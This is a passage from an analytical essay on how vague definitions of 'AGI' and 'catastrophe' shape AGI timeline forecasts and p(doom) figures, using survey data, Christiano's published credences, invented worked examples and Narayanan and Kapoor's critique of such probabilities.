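Ord agreed, but said he knew of no crisp definition that would serve the same purpose. He considered one that other forecasters have used, the year when AI could replace people in 99% of jobs that are now fully remote. Under this definition, much of the forecast depends on the last few jobs. If slightly more than 1% of remote jobs stay with people because the law requires a responsible human or clients want one, the milestone won't arrive, however powerful AI becomes. Anyone who wants to know how long there is to solve a safety problem must still forecast how the milestone relates to that deadline.

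That second forecast can be written down. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.4 that AI will be able to replace 99% of remote jobs by 2035. If it can, she thinks there is a 0.6 chance that AI will also have doubled the rate of technological progress by then, and if it can't, a 0.1 chance. Her credence that AI will have doubled the rate is

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30.

A fifth of this, 0.06, comes from futures in which the crisp milestone hasn't been reached. Someone who watched only for the milestone would miss them, so the crisp question can't replace the vague one. Ord still has reason to ask crisp questions, because events can test the 0.4, and readers who disagree with her 0.6 can substitute their own. But her 0.30 depends on where one draws a line, because "the rate of technological progress" has no agreed measure.

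### Spread from definitions and spread from uncertainty

When two published dates for AGI differ, the forecasters may expect different futures, or they may be forecasting different things. One can tell which only by comparing forecasts that have something in common:

| Dates compared | What differs | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters' median (2047) and experts' median (2050) | The people | 3 years |
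| Forecasting Research Institute: experts' 25% date (2039) and 75% date (2065) | Only the level of confidence | 26 years |
| Metaculus: weaker checklist (2028) and stronger checklist (2032) | Mainly the definition | 4 years |
| AI Impacts in 2023: every task (2047) and every occupation (2116) | The wording and the questions before it | 69 years |
| Metaculus's stronger checklist (2032) and the institute's verdict (2050) | The people and the definition | 18 years |

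The 26 years reflect uncertainty about when the panel will agree. A sharper definition would remove only the part that comes from doubt about how the panel will judge. The 69 years do not reflect what anyone knows about AI. The 18 years in the last row could come from either source, and dividing them between the two would require asking the same people both questions.

An invented example shows how to divide such a gap when the answers are available. Iris and Omar each give a median date for a checklist and for the automation of every occupation, with their 25% and 75% dates in brackets:

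| | Iris | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 2030 (2028 to 2035) | 2036 (2030 to 2050) |
| Every occupation | 2045 (2035 to 2065) | 2060 (2042 to 2090) |

Iris counts only the automation of every occupation as AGI, and she publishes "AGI: 2045". Omar counts meeting the checklist as AGI, and he publishes "AGI: 2036". Iris expects both milestones sooner than Omar does. She expects the checklist to be met in 2030, 6 years before he does, and every occupation to be automated in 2045, 15 years before he does. Her published date is later only because her definition is stricter, so someone who saw just the two published dates would take her for the more sceptical forecaster. The stricter definition adds 15 years by her forecasts and 24 by his, so there is no single figure for how much of the 9-year gap between the published dates is due to the definition.

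## What p(doom) figures are credences in

Many people who forecast AGI also state a p(doom), or "probability of doom", their credence that AI will lead to a disaster for humanity. Few of them say which disasters they mean. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists some of these figures, including 50% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and presents them as estimates of the risk that humanity loses control of superintelligent AI and goes extinct. A footnote quotes a wider definition, the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes", which could include futures where nobody dies.

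On either definition, a p(doom) is a credence in a claim like "AI causes catastrophe", and both "causes" and "catastrophe" are vague. One borderline case of a catastrophe is a future in which people permanently lose control to AI systems but nobody dies. Suppose a forecaster has these credences about what AI will do by 2100 (the figures are invented):

| Outcome | Credence |
|---|---|
| No large harm | 0.85 |
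| A tenth of people die | 0.08 |
| People permanently lose control, without deaths | 0.05 |
| Extinction | 0.02 |

If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, her p(doom) is 2%. It rises to 7% if permanent loss of control also counts, and to 15% if the death of a tenth of humanity counts too. Someone with the same credences who counts deaths but not loss of control would have a p(doom) of 10%.

The last figure shows that "catastrophe" is vague in a different way from "AGI". If a weaker system counts as AGI, so does a stronger one, and people who disagree about the word mostly disagree about how capable a system must be. But some people would call the loss of control a catastrophe and not the deaths, while others would do the reverse.

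### What counts as a cause

Suppose a small group starts a pandemic by releasing an engineered virus, and an AI model had helped them with one difficult step. Whether they would have succeeded without the model is an ordinary unknown. But even if we learned that they would have succeeded a year later with a less deadly virus, and we had a record of every message they exchanged with the model, we could still hesitate to say that AI caused the pandemic.

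The forecaster's 0.15 might divide up like this. AI systems that act against their developers' wishes account for 0.07: 0.01 for extinction, 0.05 for loss of control and 0.01 for the death of a tenth of people. People who use AI to make weapons account for 0.06, of which 0.01 is extinction. The remaining 0.02 is a war that kills a tenth of people and starts because two countries are racing to build AI. Her p(doom) then depends on both words:

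| What "AI causes" includes | Extinction | Extinction or loss of control | Any of the three harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI acting against its developers' wishes | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| Also people using AI as a weapon | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| Also a war over AI | 2% | 7% | 15% |

Some published p(doom) figures cover only misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers didn't intend). One essayist's p(doom) of 2.6% is the chance that such AI kills or disempowers everyone. The essayist gives about 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Adding the two would make the p(doom) about four times as high.

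*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks each of six risks into a chain of steps from the first hazard to the final harm. Forecasters can use such a chain to say which steps involve AI without deciding whether AI is "the cause".

Surveys often let respondents decide which catastrophes count as related to AI. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert gave a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one related to AI. Some experts attributed most of the risk to AI because they found it hard to imagine a catastrophe in which AI played no part. Others regarded the main non-AI dangers as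 separate. Two experts could therefore expect the same deaths for the same reasons and still give different figures for AI.

One could avoid the word "cause" by asking how likely these deaths are, from any source, if AI progress is rapid and if it is slow. The gap between the two answers would show how much more dangerous the forecaster thinks a world with rapid progress is, though some of the added danger might come from other differences between the two worlds.

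### One person's figures

In April 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told a podcast that there might be "a 50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. As Fortune (2023) reported, he also gave a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. Some listeners misinterpreted these numbers, so he published a longer list. It is too old to show what he thinks now, but it shows how many questions one person can answer under the heading of "doom":

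| Outcome | Christiano's credence in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI, for any reason | 20% |
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

"Powerful AI" here means AI that makes human labour obsolete. The 46% adds 22% for takeover, 9% for mass deaths without a takeover, and 15% for other irreversible mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia. Christiano wouldn't describe all of this as harm "from AI", because some of it comes from other technologies that AI speeds up. He also warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. The gap between his 20% and 22% therefore means very little, but 11% and 46% differ mostly because they are estimates of different outcomes.

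Lists of p(doom) figures usually leave out the question each figure answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* put Christiano at 10 to 20%, below the forecaster Eli Lifland at 35%. If the list had used Christiano's 46% figure instead, he would have been above Lifland. The same list included a 50% from Holden Karnofsky, described as an answer to "a somewhat related question".

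Another participant in the discussion of Christiano's figures gave 31% to doom, 36% to things turning out fine, and 33% to a future that wouldn't fit any of his categories well. The first two figures add up to only 67%, and Field's credences can also total less than 100%. But the participant attributed the remaining 33% to deep uncertainty, so only part of it can be due to vague categories.

A p(doom) can also depend on an unstated condition. Christiano gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, given the efforts people would actually make to prevent it. He thought the chance would be about 50% if people made no effort. He added that it isn't clear what "no effort" means, since companies want their products to work and voluntary safety measures are hard to separate from regulation.

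### Survey questions

Survey writers have tried in different ways to define "doom" more precisely. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to a summary by Hadshar and the institute. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000. These thresholds are arbitrary, but there would rarely be doubt about whether an outcome had crossed them.

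AI Impacts used vaguer words in its 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results for three wordings, each of which went to different people:

| What causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
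| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second outcome is a special case of the first, because an advanced AI system that humans can't control is a result of AI advances. The second outcome therefore can't be more probable than the first, yet its median estimate was twice as high. The difference between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern. Perhaps the second wording made it easier to imagine how a disaster could happen.

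Estimates of the same outcome can also vary greatly with how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors* cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in different formats. Those who had seen example odds of rare events gave much lower answers, and the largest difference between formats was a factor of nearly a million.

The questions in more recent surveys differ even more. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. On the scale in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, an outcome is catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs over $100 billion, or destroys democracy worldwide. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill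 millions". Because financial losses alone can make an outcome catastrophic on this scale, that figure is not a forecast of deaths, though a reader could easily take it for one. For example, people reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and five such years would exceed $100 billion.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey of an audience at Harvard. The organisers used the first AI Impacts wording but added "unimpeded" in brackets, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The paper suggests several reasons this is so much higher than the researchers' 16.2%, including the extra word, the two years between the surveys and the fact that the audience chose to attend.

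| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 leaders in work on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% (median) |
| Audience at Harvard | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with AI advances "unimpeded" | 50.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, mid-2026 | AI-related deaths of more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% if AI progress is rapid, 2% if slow (medians) |
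| The same experts | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion, by 2050 | 62% (median) |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | A catastrophe on the MIT scale within five years | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

Only the catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people requires any deaths. The other outcomes could happen through a loss of control, financial losses or the collapse of democracy. Because these estimates are for different outcomes, averaging them would make no sense.

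Even people who answer the same question may understand it differently. One of the 59 leaders didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like us were around. Another excluded futures in which people deliberately hand over to AI successors that share many of their values. A third asked how much control most of us have over our lives today. The 25% is therefore a median of credences in several different claims.

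### Decisions without the word

Perhaps the vagueness of "catastrophe" doesn't matter for practical purposes. A decision-maker can describe each possible outcome precisely, multiply its probability by the harm it would do, and add up the results:

expected harm = Σ P(o) × H(o),

where o stands for an outcome, P(o) is its probability and H(o) is how bad it would be.

Suppose the forecaster rates the harm of extinction as 100, permanent loss of control as 60 and the death of a tenth of people as 10. Her expected harm is 0.02 × 100 + 0.05 × 60 + 0.08 × 10 = 5.8, whether she calls her p(doom) 2%, 7% or 15%. A programme that halves the chance of losing control would prevent 0.025 × 60 = 1.5 units of expected harm. If it costs the equivalent of one unit, she can conclude that it is worth buying without deciding which outcomes count as a "catastrophe".

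On this view, p(doom) is only a summary of the distribution, and not a very good one. Someone who gives 15% to extinction and nothing to the other two harms could also report a p(doom) of 15%, but their expected harm is 15, more than two and a half times as high.

Adding up harms also works for some outcomes that are hard to classify. A commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* imagines a tyrant who rules for a thousand years, after which humanity gets another chance at a good future. The commenter thinks this is clearly not a good future, but not "irreversibly messed up" either. A forecaster can count the thousand years as a large harm without deciding which label fits.

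Often she doesn't even need the full sum. A researcher commenting on a post by Marcus says we care about p(doom) only as it relates to particular decisions, and suggests finding the probabilities at which those decisions would change. The programme above breaks even when the chance of losing control is 1 / (0.5 × 60), or about 3.3%. Anyone sure the chance is higher should buy it. Similarly, Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that our actions shouldn't change much based on whether we expect a takeover by misaligned AI to kill 25% of people or 90%.

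But it may be indeterminate how bad an outcome is. A commenter on *Quick polls on AGI doom* counts it as doom if an AI takes control without bloodshed and rapidly improves human lives but prevents humans from settling space, because so much of the future's potential value is lost. One of the 59 leaders, by contrast, thinks that permanent disempowerment may not make the future bad at all. If 5 and 90 are both reasonable ratings for loss of control, the programme prevents either 0.125 or 2.25 units of harm, and the choice of rating determines whether it is a waste of money or a bargain.

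Some of this is ordinary disagreement about values. According to a commenter on *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)*, the people who first worked on existential risk gave unusual weight to the distant future, and people who joined the debate later use "p(doom)" differently because they give the distant future less weight. Each group could have a definite view of how good or bad every outcome is. But many people's values don't determine how to weigh a comfortable life now against a lost future in space, and describing the takeover in more detail won't change that.

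I think this reply limits the argument but doesn't refute it. Suppose another programme also costs one unit but would halve the chance of all three harms. It would prevent at least 0.01 × 100 + 0.025 × 5 + 0.04 × 10 = 1.525 units, so it is worth buying on either rating. When the answer does depend on the rating, the forecaster needs a rule for acting under indeterminate stakes, which a sharper definition of "catastrophe" wouldn't provide.

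Another reply is that laws, pledges and public debate need a threshold. Suppose a company promises to stop training a model if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 5%. If the company shares the forecaster's credences, it can carry on by counting only extinction, while critics who use a broader definition can say that it broke its promise because the risk is 7% or 15%. A promise to "minimise expected harm" would be hard to use instead, because outsiders would have to agree with the company about every rating to check compliance.

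This is a good reason to have a line, but the line should be more precise than the word "catastrophe". People who write a law or a pledge can set it at a number of deaths or a sum of money, and can use expected harm to choose the figure. A precise line will still exclude some cases that matter. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a major government would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the models had already been released. Someone who wanted to know when governments would start to restrict powerful models would probably have counted it.

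Public debate is harder to fix because people repeat the figure without the definition. They also interpret the same figure differently. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

### How much of the disagreement is verbal

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the disagreement over p(doom) comes from different definitions. Researchers would have to ask the same people how likely they think various precisely described outcomes are, and which of those outcomes they count as doom. They could then recalculate each person's figure using everyone else's definition.

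The closest thing to a measurement of how people define doom is a question that only 21 people answered in a December 2025 forum poll. About 80% of them didn't count disempowerment as doom. The other 20% presumably did, so if their credences matched the invented ones above, their p(doom) figures could be several times higher than the majority's.

The discussion of Christiano's list includes a clearer example. A reader whose own credence in an irreversibly bad future was 80 to 90% had thought that Christiano's was nearer 20% than 50%. When he saw the 46% figure, he realised that their views were closer than that. If we take the reader's credence as 85% and his guess at Christiano's as 20%, the apparent gap was 65 points and the real one was 39, so about two-fifths of the apparent disagreement was verbal.

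Other disagreements remain even when people share a definition. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. It defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse of the world's economy or population that lasts a million years. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%. Different meanings of "doom" can't explain this gap, though it is larger than most because the institute picked people who disagreed strongly.

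The choice of definition still affected the size of the gap. The institute also asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100. The medians were 32% and 1%, a ratio of 32 to 1. One reader objected that the main definition would exclude most AI takeovers, because he expected them to leave some people alive and the economy growing fast. The researchers had first tried to stay closer to Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, which includes an unrecoverable dystopia and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They dropped both because they couldn't find satisfactory rules for deciding when either had happened.

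Christiano's own answers differ by a factor of about four, depending on the outcome. Two people whose p(doom) figures differ by that much or less may therefore just mean different outcomes by "doom", which is worth checking before looking for a deeper reason. If their figures differ by a factor of a hundred, they almost certainly expect different things to happen.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

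The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these figures, however carefully people define them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a trusted theory, or asking people to rely on her record.

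They argue that none of these works for extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event is much like losing control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can use the frequency of small impacts and the physics of big ones to calculate the risk from large asteroids, but there is no comparable theory of technology and politics.

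A record of good forecasts is also weak evidence that a forecaster's probabilities for very rare events are accurate. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything they are asked about, but the second never reports a figure below 1%. She could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, she is wrong about only 1% of events, and her average Brier score is less than 0.000001 worse than the first's. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

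The trillion figure depends on their assumption that the two people forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and by my rough calculation about 80,000 questions would be enough. That is still far more than anyone answers, and no one will ever score a forecast of extinction.

This complaint is about evidence, so defining terms more precisely doesn't resolve it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined extinction exactly, but its median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. If a decision-maker's evidence about losing control were equally poor, she couldn't tell whether the risk was above the 3.3% at which the programme breaks even. Adding up expected harms avoids the vague word but still requires a probability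 for each outcome.

Narayanan and Kapoor separately complain that AGI forecasts can be vague in meaning even when the evidence for them is good. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they thought this definition was too weak to matter for policy.

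One of their readers argued that the meaning of p(doom) is also unclear. We can ask how likely an asteroid is to destroy us if nobody tries to divert it. But AI exists only because people build it, and making it do what its users want is part of making a good product, so "AI without any safety work" isn't a clear baseline. Better evidence wouldn't tell us which efforts to leave out of that baseline.

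Critics of the essay mostly accept that the numbers are unreliable but dispute what follows from that. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and one critic asked why governments shouldn't also want policies that would help if the risk is high. The critic is right that unreliable estimates don't show the risk is low. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, defends probabilities as a complement to scenario planning and a way to hold forecasters accountable.

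Forecasters can realistically be held accountable for their answers to the institute's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion, which could be settled within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasts of milestones and economic effects, where people can build a track record. But a forecaster who does well on such questions has shown little about how well she can estimate the risk of extinction.
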